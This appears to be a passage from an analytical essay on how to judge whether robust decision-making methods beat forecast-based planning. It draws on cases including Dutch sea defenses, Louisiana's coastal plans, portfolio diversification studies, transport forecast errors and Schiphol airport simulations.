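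Whether it is safe to study the problem before building depends on how long the building takes. If the sea rises by r a year and new defenses take L years to plan and build, work has to start while the existing defenses still have a margin of at least

M = r × L

If the sea rises 1 centimeter a year and planning and building take 30 years, the Dutch would have to start with 30 centimeters to spare. If the rise speeds up to 2 centimeters a year, they would need 60 centimeters. A trigger set for the slower rise would then come too late, even if officials acted on it the same day. Officials can catch the change through monitoring only if the faster rise shows up in the measurements early enough, and scientists disagree about whether it would if Antarctic ice loss were the cause.

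The recalibration is a check on whether the strategies are still good enough given new knowledge. That is sensible for an agency deciding what to do next, but it does not show whether the country would have done better with another plan. After 2020 an evaluator could say that officials had reviewed the evidence on time, while whether they reacted on time depends on what the ice sheet does.

### Louisiana's coastal master plans

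RAND's methods most directly influenced what a government planned to build in Louisiana. The state is losing land to the sea, and its Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority publishes a master plan of projects to slow the loss and reduce flooding. For the 2012 plan, RAND developed a model of flood damage and a planning tool that searched for the best set of projects within a budget under different assumptions about sea level, sinking land and storms. The analysts compared the results across these scenarios, so the approach combined optimization with a test of robustness.

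One of the projects in that plan was the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion. It would have sent muddy river water through a gated channel in the bank of the Mississippi to rebuild the wetlands to the west, as floods did before people built levees. Construction began in 2023, with money from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill settlement. The state canceled the project in July 2025, when its estimated cost was about $3 billion and more than $600 million had already been spent.

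The administration of Governor Jeff Landry pointed to rising costs, lawsuits and the suspension of a federal permit. It also shared oyster and shrimp fishers' concern that so much fresh water would ruin their catch, and it proposed a smaller diversion elsewhere. Conservation groups replied that the state was abandoning the project with the strongest scientific support. They argued that land built by the alternative, pumping dredged mud into the marshes, starts to sink again, whereas a diversion keeps supplying sediment.

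By cancelling the diversion, the state dropped a central part of its plan. This does not show that the planning method chose badly, because nobody will see how much land the diversion would have built or how the fisheries would have fared. But the tests had a gap. Their scenarios varied the physical environment, while the project ran into trouble over its cost, its permit and a change of governor. Analysts could have asked how the plan would perform if the state dropped its largest diversion halfway through, and which other projects would still be worth building.

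Louisiana also has the only review among these cases that compares what the state and its partners built with an alternative. That review is the replay of Hurricane Isaac described earlier, which used an unrepaired coast for comparison. Most of the estimated benefit came from the levees and floodwalls around New Orleans, which federal engineers had designed and largely built before RAND's tools shaped the 2012 plan. The replay therefore provides almost no evidence about the method behind the master plans.

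## Comparing results across many decisions

The Colorado, Thames, Dutch and Louisiana reviews each cover one plan and one run of events. An evaluator with records of many decisions can average out good and bad luck. Suppose 100 towns with unrelated weather build the robust defense from the earlier flood example, and each has a 10 percent chance of a severe future. About ten will have a severe flood, and the average gain will be close to the true figure of $10 million per town.

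The average gain across 100 towns may not be very close to the expected gain. A severe flood has a 10% chance of occurring and changes a town's gain by $200 million, so the standard deviation of that gain is $200 million × √(0.1 × 0.9) = $60 million. The average over 100 towns therefore has a standard error of $60 million / √100 = $6 million, and the evaluator would usually see an average between −$2 million and $22 million.

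### What pooling requires

The decisions have to be similar enough for their average result to be informative, such as a hundred town flood defenses rather than a mixture of flood defenses, insurance laws and airport plans. The evaluator also needs one measure of success for all of them, chosen in advance, that includes what each plan cost. If the evaluator counts only flood damage, the method that leads to more construction will nearly always score better.

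The records must show which method produced each plan. Agencies use the word "robust" loosely, and some may run a robust analysis only after they have chosen a plan. Among planners who rely on forecasts, some use a single number and others a full probability distribution.

The hardest condition to meet is that agencies using RDM resemble those that don't. An agency that can afford RDM probably also has better engineers and more money for repairs, or it may have turned to RDM because its problems were unusually bad. Assigning methods to agencies at random would remove both biases. A regulator could come close by requiring RDM from every utility with more than, say, 100,000 customers. An evaluator could then compare utilities just above that size with those just below it, which should otherwise be much alike.

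### Twenty utilities in one drought

Even a large collection of decisions may contain little information if the same event determines many of the results. Let n be the number of utilities, σ² the variance of the gain that each gets from a robust plan compared with its rival plan, and ρ the correlation between the gains of any two utilities. The variance of the average gain is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

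Independent decisions would give the same variance if their number were

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If one drought hits twenty utilities and ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between gains | Effective sample, 20 utilities | Effective sample, 100 utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Adding more utilities from the same drought hardly helps, because the effective sample cannot exceed 1/ρ. Including separate droughts is more useful. If the twenty utilities lie in four regions with unrelated weather, five in each, they count as 4 × 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 6.7 independent decisions. That is still far fewer than the 36 independent outcomes the auditor needed in the flood example.

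Comparing users of RDM with non-users in the same drought accounts for the harm that the drought did to everyone, but not for its effect on which plans look good. Utilities that bought extra supply will do better than the others in dry years and worse in wet ones.

### Equal shares against optimized portfolios

Stock markets meet most of these conditions. Researchers know what every share earned, whether or not a particular investor bought it, and a small investor's trades barely move prices. Researchers can therefore calculate almost exactly what the rival plan would have earned. They can also apply both methods to the same data, so it doesn't matter which investors prefer which method.

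The forecast-based method here is *mean-variance optimization*, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculates the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. Under the simple alternative, the *1/N rule*, the investor puts an equal share of the money into each of N assets and uses no estimates.

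DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 optimizing models against the 1/N rule on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better. They used three measures: the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns; the safe return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio; and the amount of trading required.

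An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), gives the details. The datasets contained monthly returns on sectors and industries of the American stock market, national stock indexes, and groups of American shares sorted by company size and value. For each month, the researchers estimated the models from the previous 60 or 120 months, set the portfolio weights and recorded the return in the following month. The table compares the monthly Sharpe ratios of the basic optimizer and the 1/N rule.

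| Dataset | Optimizer with hindsight | Optimizer on later data | 1/N rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| American shares by size and value, with four market factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The optimizer did far better than equal shares when it had the entire history, but it did worse in every dataset when tested on data it had not seen.

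A two-asset example from the draft shows why. Both assets truly return 8 percent a year with the same volatility, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If m₁ and m₂ are the estimated returns and c is the correlation, the optimizer's weight on the first asset is

(m₁ − c·m₂) / ((1 − c)(m₁ + m₂))

Suppose the investor estimates the first return at 9 percent instead of 8. The weight becomes (9 − 7.92) / (0.01 × 17), or about 6.35. Because of this one-point error, the optimizer would produce an absurd portfolio, with 635 percent of the investor's money in the first asset, funded by a 535 percent short position in the second. The 1/N rule would still give the right portfolio.

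### How much data the optimizer would need

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with figures typical of the American stock market, the basic optimizer would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the 1/N rule with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. In practice, investors use five or ten years of data.

Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reached nearly the same figures by another route. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and h the number of assets divided by the number of months of data. When both numbers are large, the estimated portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of about

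S × √((1 − h) / (1 + h/S²))

If the 1/N rule achieves a fraction d of the best ratio, the optimizer wins only when

h < (1 − d²) / (1 + d²/S²)

Yuan and Zhou take d = 0.85 and a monthly S of 0.144, close to that of the S&P 500. The limit on h is then about 0.0078, so 25 assets require roughly 3,200 months. They also explain why d can be so high. If one common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out, the 1/N rule approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows.

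### Challenges to the portfolio result

Later researchers have questioned the choice of data, period and forecasts. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023 in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*. They again found no strategy that always performed best, but optimized strategies had a significantly better Sharpe ratio in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the original. They attribute the increase to more volatile markets.

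The 19 wins are less impressive than they look. They come from 72 comparisons (12 strategies on six datasets), and at the 10 percent significance level about seven would occur by luck if no strategy were really better. Twelve of the 19 also come from two datasets built largely from the same groups of American shares, so they are not fully independent, just as outcomes affected by a shared drought are not.

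More data helped the optimizers. When Gelmini and Uberti used all past returns instead of the latest ten years, the basic optimizer's Sharpe ratio on industry portfolios rose from 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for equal shares.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington argue in *In Defense of Optimization* (2025) that studies favoring the 1/N rule gave the optimizer poor forecasts by projecting five years of returns forward. In their earlier tests, optimization did better than equal shares once they used simple, sensible expectations. Kritzman and Turkington have a commercial interest in the answer because they have positions at State Street, an investment company. But Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, also conclude that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimizing. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that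 optimized weights can compete better over longer horizons, where estimation noise is less severe.

The choice of cases can also make optimizing rules look better than they are. In *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive diversification*, Li (2016) tested 13 optimizing rules that other researchers had presented as better than 1/N. All 13 beat 1/N on a popular dataset of 25 groups of shares. Li then formed 6,000 datasets by drawing American shares at random, and no rule beat 1/N significantly in more than 10 percent of them. Most did worse than 1/N on average. The 6,000 datasets come from the same market history, so they are not independent tests, but they show how misleading one convenient dataset can be. An evaluator who pools only well-known RDM projects could be misled in the same way.

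The portfolio result supports a simple rule, 1/N, that ignores forecasts in a setting where forecasts are noisy and small errors have large effects on the choice. RDM is very different from this rule because it simulates futures, searches for the conditions in which a plan fails and sets triggers for later action. An investor can also undo a bad choice the next month, which a city can't easily do after building a reservoir.

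In the draft, one of the portfolio rules that failed to beat 1/N was itself a "robust" rule, which Garlappi, Uppal and Wang had designed to allow for errors in the estimated returns. This result counts against treating 1/N and robust methods as one family. If the study is evidence for anything in planning, it supports including a very simple plan in the comparison. DeMiguel and colleagues recommend 1/N as a benchmark and say they are not advocating it as an investment strategy.

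### Firms that plan with scenarios

Outside finance, the evidence is much weaker. In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis published a study of British water companies and information technology consulting firms. They linked scenario planning, in which managers discuss several ways the future might unfold, to faster growth, higher return on capital and higher profitability.

Strong firms may simply be more likely to use scenarios, perhaps because they can spare the staff. Suppose that there are 50 strong firms, which grow by 8 percent a year, and 50 weak ones, which grow by 2 percent, and that scenario planning has no effect on either. If 30 strong firms and 10 weak ones use it, the users grow by an average of

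(30 × 8 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 6.5 percent

and the other 60 firms by 4 percent. A survey would find a gap of 2.5 percentage points in favor of a useless method. Comparing firms of similar strength before they adopted scenarios would remove this gap, but only if the researchers could measure strength properly.

Profit is also a poor measure of how well a water company plans. The company's prices depend on a regulator, and an investment in drought protection may lower profits for years before it proves useful. Scenario planning also differs from RDM, because managers can discuss four futures at length without simulating a plan in any of them. Even a convincing link between scenario planning and profit would therefore be little evidence of whether choosing plans by robustness works.

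### Fisheries with and without tested rules

Fisheries could provide a better comparison. Managers of some stocks use simulation-tested catch rules, like the one for southern bluefin tuna, while others set catches from a yearly best estimate of the stock. Scientists already express the condition of many stocks on a common scale, as a percentage of the unfished level. But no study seems to have compared the two groups while allowing for the differences between them.

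Fish stocks managed under simulation-tested rules differ greatly from other stocks. Managers need years of monitoring data to build the simulations, so tested rules will be more common for valuable, closely watched stocks. Some commissions also adopt such rules after a collapse. The southern bluefin tuna stock has partly recovered from its collapse, but almost any rule that kept catches low enough would have allowed that. A fair study would match stocks by starting condition, value and monitoring, and would count the catch that fishers gave up as well as the fish left in the sea.

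### Forty-five pairs of disasters

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts from around the world. The two events in each pair struck the same place, on average 16 years apart. Experts rated how the severity of the event, the people and property exposed, their vulnerability and the resulting harm had changed from the first event to the second, on a scale from −2 (a large decrease) to +2 (a large increase).

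Vulnerability fell in 80 percent of the pairs, which suggests that societies learn from disasters. For floods, the change in harm correlated about equally with changes in severity (0.64), vulnerability (0.60) and exposure (0.55). For droughts, the change in harm did not correlate significantly with the change in vulnerability.

Seven of the second events were much more severe than the first, and six of those seven did more harm. A 2014 rainstorm in Malmö, Sweden, overwhelmed the sewers and caused about €66 million in direct damage, compared with €6 million a few years earlier. Cape Town added a dam to its water system in 2009, but the drought of 2015 to 2018 lasted four years, twice as long as the previous one, and left the city with almost no water in reserve. Kreibich and colleagues point out that levees and reservoirs work up to a design limit, and that authorities usually improve them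 only after a disaster.

Advocates of robust methods can fairly say that testing plans against events more severe than the last one addresses this weakness. But the data don't show which cities had run such tests, or whether those cities fared better. A forecast-based planner who gave enough weight to rare storms would also have prepared for them.

In two pairs, the second event was more severe but did less harm. Barcelona's damage fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, after the city had spent about €136 million on structural works alone. If the 2018 storm would have done as much damage as the 1995 storm without the works, the works saved about €30 million, and the city would need between four and five such storms to recover their cost. Danube flood damage in Germany and Austria fell from €4 billion in 2002 to €2.32 billion in 2013, after about €3.6 billion of spending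 on flood management. The true savings were probably larger, because both later events were more severe. Kreibich and colleagues rate the harm but not the cost of preventing it, so their measure can't show whether a cheaper plan would have been better.

The researchers acknowledge that the ratings also involve judgment. They had several experts review each rating, and they recalculated the correlations 1,000 times with a random 80 percent of the pairs, and the pattern held. These checks guard against the influence of a few odd cases, but not against a bias all the experts share, such as rating management as improved because they know the second disaster did less harm.

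### The record of traffic and cost forecasts

Forecasts are easier to check than robust analyses because a forecaster commits to a number. *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (McCahill, 2019) summarizes a US National Academies report that compared forecasts for 1,291 road projects with the traffic that followed. The average difference was about 17 percent, down from about 28 percent in the 1990s. Actual traffic was typically about 6 percent below the forecast, a modest bias. Transport agencies often lose old forecasts, so the comparison may overrepresent the more careful ones.

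An error of 17 percent often doesn't change what a planner builds. Suppose a road needs one lane in each direction for every 20,000 vehicles a day. With a forecast of 30,000, the planner builds two lanes in each direction, which is still the right number if traffic is 17 percent lower (24,900) or higher (35,100). With a forecast of 38,000, traffic that is 17 percent higher comes to about 44,500, and the road needs a third lane in each direction. According to presentation slides from the National Academies, 95 percent of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane.

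Rail forecasts have been much worse. Costs in 58 rail projects exceeded the estimates by an average of 45 percent, and passenger numbers on new lines averaged 51 percent below the forecasts. If a project's benefits are proportional to its passengers, a forecast benefit of twice the cost becomes

2 × 0.49 / 1.45 ≈ 0.68

so a project that seemed to return two euros for every euro spent would return less than one. Errors of this size do change decisions.

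Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, whose work made such figures widely known, blame intentional misrepresentation by project developers. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that honest forecasts can produce the same pattern. Suppose that two projects each have true benefits of 100, that an analyst is equally likely to estimate either at 80 or 120, and that the government builds the one with the higher estimate. At least one estimate is 120 three times out of four, so the winning estimate averages

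0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110

The completed project will disappoint by 10 on average, although the analyst's estimates are right on average across all proposals. Eliasson and Fosgerau conclude that this selection effect is bound to arise whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead. Deception may also contribute to the disappointing results.

A broader sample keeps researchers from studying only notorious failures. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) examines the accuracy of cost estimates for Swedish transport projects from 2004 to 2022. But even a complete list of a government's approved projects omits proposals it rejected because their estimates looked poor.

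The same selection effect applies to robust methods. If analysts compare fifty plans across a few hundred simulated futures, the plan with the highest robustness score ranks first partly because the model happens to omit some of its weaknesses, so the score will tend to overstate how well the plan will do.

### Why bad forecasts don't settle the matter

Planners can often correct a forecast rather than abandon forecasting. In *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy*, Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2021) use past errors to turn a single traffic forecast into a range of likely outcomes. A railway planner could similarly require forecast benefits of three times the cost, so that an average project would roughly break even. Uncorrected forecasts are therefore a weak benchmark for judging robust methods.

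*Optimism bias in project appraisal*, an earlier version of Eliasson and Fosgerau's paper, uses a database of projects to show that benefit-cost ratios can still help governments choose among projects even when costs and benefits are highly uncertain. A government ranking twenty roads needs the better ones near the top, and estimates that are all 30 percent too high can still put them there.

Long-range energy forecasts are a harder case because there are few separate episodes to learn from. The 1970s projections of American energy use, for example, failed largely because of the 1973 oil shock, and dozens of projections that miss the same change count as little more than one failure. Past errors of this kind are therefore a poor guide to the next one. This is a reasonable argument for testing plans against a wider set of futures, but it is not evidence that planners who did so chose better.

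Robust plans also depend on estimates that can be wrong, and poor cost forecasts can weaken the case for them. In the flood example, if the forecast extra cost of $10 million for the robust defense overran by 45 percent, the average for the rail projects, the town would pay an extra $14.5 million. The defense would then be worth building only if the chance of a severe future were above 7.25 percent, instead of 5 percent.

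## Testing the methods in simulated futures

When a real decision is made, no one sees how the rival plan would have turned out, and luck and politics affect the result of the chosen one. In a computer model, an analyst can run both plans for the same airport or lake through thousands of futures and compare the results, but the analyst has to invent those futures.

### A ladder of evidence from medicine

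In their 2010 paper, Kwakkel and colleagues compared this kind of test to animal studies in medicine, adapting a scheme that Frey and Dym had published in 2006 for engineering design methods. Kwakkel, Cunningham and van der Pas had already drawn an analogy with medicine in *Evaluation of Infrastructure Planning Approaches* (2009).

| Evidence for a medical treatment | Evidence for a planning method |
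|---|---|
| Theory | Theory from fields such as decision science and political science |
| Animal studies | Computer experiments on plans across many futures, and games with students |
| Laboratory experiments | Games with real decision-makers |
| Natural experiments | Case studies of successful long-term plans |
| Clinical trials | ? |

Kwakkel and colleagues argue that a computer model needs to resemble the real system only partly, much as a mouse only partly resembles a patient. But drug researchers can count how often results in mice held up in patients, because clinical trials followed. Planners have no comparable record of real outcomes, so they don't know how often an advantage in a simulation carries over to a real city. The case studies can't show how often a method fails either, because they cover only successful plans.

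### A fixed and an adaptive plan for Schiphol

The 2010 experiment compared two plans for Schiphol over thirty years. Unlike the comparison for 1995 to 2007, it looked ahead.

Under the fixed master plan, a new runway opens in 2020. Between 2015 and 2020, the airport also moves up to 70,000 flights a year to two smaller airports, Lelystad and Eindhoven, but sets no limit on flights. Under the adaptive plan, the airport prepares the same measures but builds nothing at first. It starts on the runway when traffic passes 450,000 flights a year, and the runway opens five years later. As traffic approaches 510,000, it moves flights to the smaller airports. If the area exposed to heavy aircraft noise grows by 20 percent, it limits the number of flights, and at 50 percent it tightens the limit.

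Kwakkel and colleagues varied demand, the mix of long-haul and short-haul aircraft, population, wind, and the pace of improvement in engines and air traffic control. They chose 40 cases by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads a small sample evenly across each variable's range. They ran each plan 50 times in every case, with a new random path for demand each time, for a total of 2,000 runs per plan.

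| Lowest and highest result across all runs | Master plan | Adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Largest noise area, km² | 17.3 to 44.9 | 17.3 to 40.0 |
| Noise area after thirty years, km² | 2.4 to 44.2 | 6.7 to 37.8 |
| Expected casualties on the ground, cumulative | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Use of runway capacity after thirty years (1 = full) | 0.06 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Accumulated unmet demand, flights | 0 to 540,449 | 0 to 948,461 |

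For an overall comparison, they took five measures: casualties, capacity use, unmet demand, noise area and carbon monoxide emissions. They rescaled each from 0 (the worst result in any run) to 1 (the best) and combined the five values z₁ to z₅ into one score:

score = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄² + z₅²)

The adaptive plan had fewer low scores and slightly fewer of the highest ones. Kwakkel and colleagues concluded that it reduces the risk of bad outcomes without much reducing the chance of good ones, and that airports should seriously consider such plans.

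### What the ranges hide

They treated a narrower range of outcomes as a sign of lower risk, but a range can also narrow because the best outcomes disappear. After thirty years, the smallest noise area was 2.4 km² under the master plan and 6.7 km² under the adaptive plan. A plan that led to 40 km² of noise in every future would have no range, but that would not make it better for people living nearby.

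Kwakkel and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for the futures in which the master plan produces little noise. The plan sends flights to other airports even when demand is low, and the model didn't count the noise at those airports. Counting it would make the master plan look worse.

Unmet demand is harder to dismiss. The adaptive plan's worst result was 75 percent higher than the master plan's, a difference of about 408,000 flights over thirty years, because its noise triggers limit traffic. Residents might accept that in return for less noise, but an airline might not. In 99 percent of the cases, though, unmet demand was close to the best value.

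The overall score isn't conclusive, because squaring the values rewards uneven results, even though the plans being tested are meant to do acceptably on every measure. An airport that scores 0.5 on all five measures gets √1.25, or about 1.12, while one with a perfect result on two measures and the worst possible result on the other three gets √2, or about 1.41.

Each limit in the table also comes from a single run out of 2,000. Since every run drew a new path for demand, the two plans may have been tested on different extremes. Running both plans on the same 2,000 paths would remove this difference without extra computation.

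The experiment left out costs, which Kwakkel and colleagues expected to favor the adaptive plan because it avoids building a runway that nobody needs. Yzer, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policies*, tested this in a later Schiphol case and found that the adaptive plan had the better balance of costs and benefits. They call the result a first indication. Three of the four also worked on the 2010 experiment, so it is not an independent check.

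### The traffic that came

To simulate demand, Kwakkel and colleagues fitted three probability curves to yearly growth at the world's 30 largest airports from 2000 to 2008. They measured the fit by *log likelihood*, where a value closer to zero is better. The Cauchy curve, whose fat tails make extreme changes much more common, fitted best at −777.6, followed by the lognormal at −779.8 and the gamma at −785.1.

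The data are therefore about nine times (e²·²) as probable under the Cauchy curve as under the lognormal, though the real evidence is weaker than that because airports share the same booms and slumps. Kwakkel and colleagues chose the lognormal because a Cauchy curve can generate a fall in demand of more than 100 percent, which is impossible. But they could have cut the curve off at 100 percent, or run the experiment with both curves.

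A rough calculation from the fits, assuming the data consisted of 240 growth rates (30 airports over eight years), gives the lognormal curve a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Under that curve, traffic would practically never fall by more than half in one year, whereas under the Cauchy curve it would do so about once every 50 to 100 years. In 2020, the pandemic cut Schiphol's traffic from about 497,000 flights to about 227,000, a fall of 54 percent.

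Schiphol's traffic had recovered to about 474,000 flights by 2024. Neither curve would have described this recovery, because the experiment simulated demand as a random walk, in which each year's growth starts from the previous year's level and nothing pulls demand back after a shock.

Schiphol's actual traffic narrowly passed 450,000 commercial flights in 2015. Under the adaptive plan, construction of a new runway would have started then, and the runway would have opened in 2020. Under the master plan, it would also have opened in 2020. The Dutch never built the runway, but both plans would have delivered it in the year that traffic fell by half, so what actually happened can't show which plan handled that decision better.

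By 2018 a limit of 500,000 flights a year was holding traffic down, so the number of flights no longer measured demand. The government proposed a lower limit of 440,000 in 2022 and set one of 478,000 from November 2025. These limits count somewhat in favor of the adaptive plan, which allowed for them, while the master plan assumed none would be necessary. But both plans relied on Lelystad to take flights from Schiphol, and Lelystad had still not opened to holiday flights in 2025.

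### Three ways of searching for a robust plan

Running plans on futures that nobody used in designing them is a stricter test. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, did this for three versions of RDM. They used the *lake problem*, a standard invented case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake. Pollution X changes from one year to the next as follows:

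Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + Yₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q) − b·Xₜ

Here aₜ is the town's pollution, Yₜ is a random natural inflow, b is the rate at which the lake loses pollution, and q controls how much pollution returns from the sediment. Beyond a critical level, the sediment returns so much that the lake stays polluted unless someone cleans it up. The town wants economic benefit, low peak pollution, a low chance of crossing the critical level, and few abrupt policy changes.

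All three versions start with a computer search for promising plans. The first searches for the best plans in a single reference future. The second repeats the search in four more futures where the first set of plans did badly. The third looks for plans that pass fixed thresholds in as many of 50 sampled futures as possible. Bartholomew and Kwakkel then scored each plan by the share of 10,000 new futures in which it passed.

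In the table, a plan "survives" if no other plan from any search is at least as robust on all four goals and more robust on at least one. The reference score measures how good a range of trade-offs the plans offer in the first search's reference future, and higher is better.

| Futures used in the search | Surviving plans, fixed yearly schedule | Surviving plans, rule applied every year | Reference score, fixed schedule | Reference score, yearly rule |
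|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 90 | 6 of 110 | 0.283 | 0.361 |
| 5 | 25 of 291 | 58 of 209 | 0.268 | 0.325 |
| 50 | 7 of 7 | 22 of 22 | 0.053 | 0.237 |

Every plan from the 50-future search survived, and almost none from the single-future search did. But the 50-future plans lost much of their score in the reference future, about 80 percent for fixed schedules and a third for yearly rules. The pattern was less clear when the town could change its releases only every ten years, because the five-future search then found plans that protected the lake more reliably, while the 50-future search found plans with more economic benefit.

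Bartholomew and Kwakkel generally recommend the five-future search as a compromise. For fixed schedules, it took 2.5 million evaluations of the lake model, compared with 15 million for the 50-future search.

None of the three searches is a forecast-based method. The first comes close because it optimizes for one future, but it would be a poor substitute for one. In its reference future, the lake loses pollution at a rate of 0.42, near the top of the tested range of 0.1 to 0.45, and the rate is lower in about 91 percent of the 10,000 futures. A forecaster who had picked a rate near the middle would probably have found plans that held up better.

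The test also gave the 50-future search two advantages. Its 50 futures came from the same ranges as the 10,000, and it searched for plans using the same thresholds that decided the final scores. The result shows that 50 futures were enough to represent those ranges, but not how the plans would do if the ranges were wrong, as the range for air traffic was at Schiphol.

### Whoever chooses the futures largely chooses the winner

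The flood example from earlier shows the circularity in its simplest form. Averaging results over a scenario set treats the share of severe futures in the set as their probability. The robust defense has the better average when 10 of 100 futures are severe, and the cheaper one does when 2 are, so the result depends on how many severe futures the analyst included.

The choice of measure can also determine the result. The robust defense passed in both futures under the $50 million limit and failed in both under the $5 million limit, so its score depended on the limit, whichever of the two futures was used.

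The range of futures simulated can also change which airport plan does best. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2012 experiment by Kwakkel and others in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when future demand varied over a narrow range, but worse when the range was wide. It also cites a 2019 study by Phadnis of four ways for competing businesses to make decisions, in which the best one again depended on how widely conditions varied. Two planners who disagree about how much demand will vary can therefore run honest simulations that favor different plans.

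In their experiment, McPhail and colleagues found that the choice of futures had less effect. They scored 4,611 plans for the lake problem on many sets of futures, which they spread evenly, clustered around four points or arranged from worst to best. A plan's robustness often changed by more than 10 percent from one set to another, but the ranking of the plans usually stayed much the same. However, all the sets came from the same ranges, and all the plans came from searches in one reference future. The experiment suggests that, at least for this lake, how analysts sample within the ranges matters less than how they set the ranges.

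Rankings have been less stable in studies of real rivers. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) reports that the ranking of water users by robustness depended on how researchers generated the futures. Analysts who don't assign probabilities to the futures still make assumptions about the range of each factor and whether the factors vary independently. For a reservoir in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found important differences between designs optimized under different groups of climate scenarios.

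An evaluator can examine what each method can do instead of inventing futures. *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems*, a 2025 assessment from Lincoln University in New Zealand, does this for problems in which several uncertain conditions interact and one measure can help or undermine another. It sets two criteria for handling such problems, applies them to a range of methods using a simplified case, and uses the results to extend an existing classification of the methods. This work can help an agency find a tool that fits its problem. But a method can meet both criteria and still lead to worse plans than a forecast would, so the assessment belongs near the theory row of the medical ladder.

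### A stronger rival

Schiphol's master plan was an easy opponent because its runway opened in 2020 whatever happened to demand. A competent forecaster would update the forecast every year. If traffic is D, it grows at a rate g, and a runway takes five years to build, the forecaster should start building when traffic is on course to reach the limit C in five years:

D · (1 + g)⁵ ≥ C

With C = 510,000 and growth of 2.5 percent a year, this gives D ≥ 451,000, almost exactly the adaptive plan's trigger of 450,000. The trigger therefore amounts to a fixed growth forecast. A forecaster who updated the forecast every year would start earlier when growth sped up and later when it slowed, and might have done better than the adaptive plan.

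For water supply, *Risk, robustness and water resources planning under uncertainty* starts with risk-based planning, a suitable approach to compare the methods against. Managers who use it keep investing until another dollar spent reduces expected losses by only a dollar. They use probabilities and can take rare droughts into account.

The two plans also have to be tested under the same conditions. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) advises against the common practice of comparing the ordinary plan's result in the expected future with the robust plan's result in its worst future. That comparison mixes the effect of the plan with the effect of the future.

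*InFlow* (2026), a study of seasonal energy storage, comes closer to a fair test. It ran robust and ordinary operating policies on the same 3,000 random sequences of water inflow. When the model behind the policies was right, the robust policy cost slightly more on average but much less in the worst tenth of years. When the dry-season model was wrong in the unfavorable direction, the difference in average cost was too small to distinguish from zero, and the robust policy still gave protection in bad years. The robust policy guards against this kind of error, so testing an error in the other direction would also have been useful.

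*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) goes further by calculating how each rule performs under every possible set of true probabilities. The rules range from taking the estimated model as correct to being increasingly robust, and the paper looks for the best amount of robustness. That amount still depends on the criterion used to combine the results, but readers can see how it changes from one criterion to another.

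A model can have the wrong structure as well as the wrong numbers. Kwakkel and colleagues used a single model of the airport because they saw little uncertainty in how an airport works. When it is less clear how a system works, evaluators can run both plans through models that other teams built with different structures. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) describes how such comparisons, usually with matched inputs, can reveal the effects of modelers' choices and unconscious biases. If the robust plan does better in only one of four models, its advantage may come from how that model was built.

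### Letting someone else choose the future

Analysts can use the past to test methods against futures they did not choose. Liu, Pianosi and Mijic (2026), in *A benchmarking framework to enhance cost-efficiency in water systems resilience planning*, simulated flood planning in Luton, England, as if planners had made each decision without knowing the climate that followed. They compared the results with the cheapest plan in hindsight. The real options method, which delays commitments until more is known, led to far too little investment in the early years. Revising the method raised the cost by 16.5 percent and reduced the shortfall in protection by 74.7 percent.

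They revised the method after seeing it fail on that same record, so the improvement needs testing on another town or period. They also didn't discount later costs, which makes early investment look cheaper than it would in an ordinary appraisal. No planner could have known the cheapest possible plan in advance, so comparing results with it shows how much room there was to improve, not whether a forecast would have done better.

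Outsiders can also write the simulated future and keep it secret from the planners. *The Battle of the Water Futures* (Zanutto, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams planned 75 years of an imaginary Dutch water network. The organizers gave projections for factors such as population but warned that the outcome might fall outside them. They told the teams which results mattered, such as cost, reliability, emissions and affordability, but not how they would rank the entries. After every 25 simulated years, the teams learned what had happened and could revise their plans. Zanutto and colleagues explain that nobody had systematically tested the main approaches to planning water networks under uncertainty against each other.

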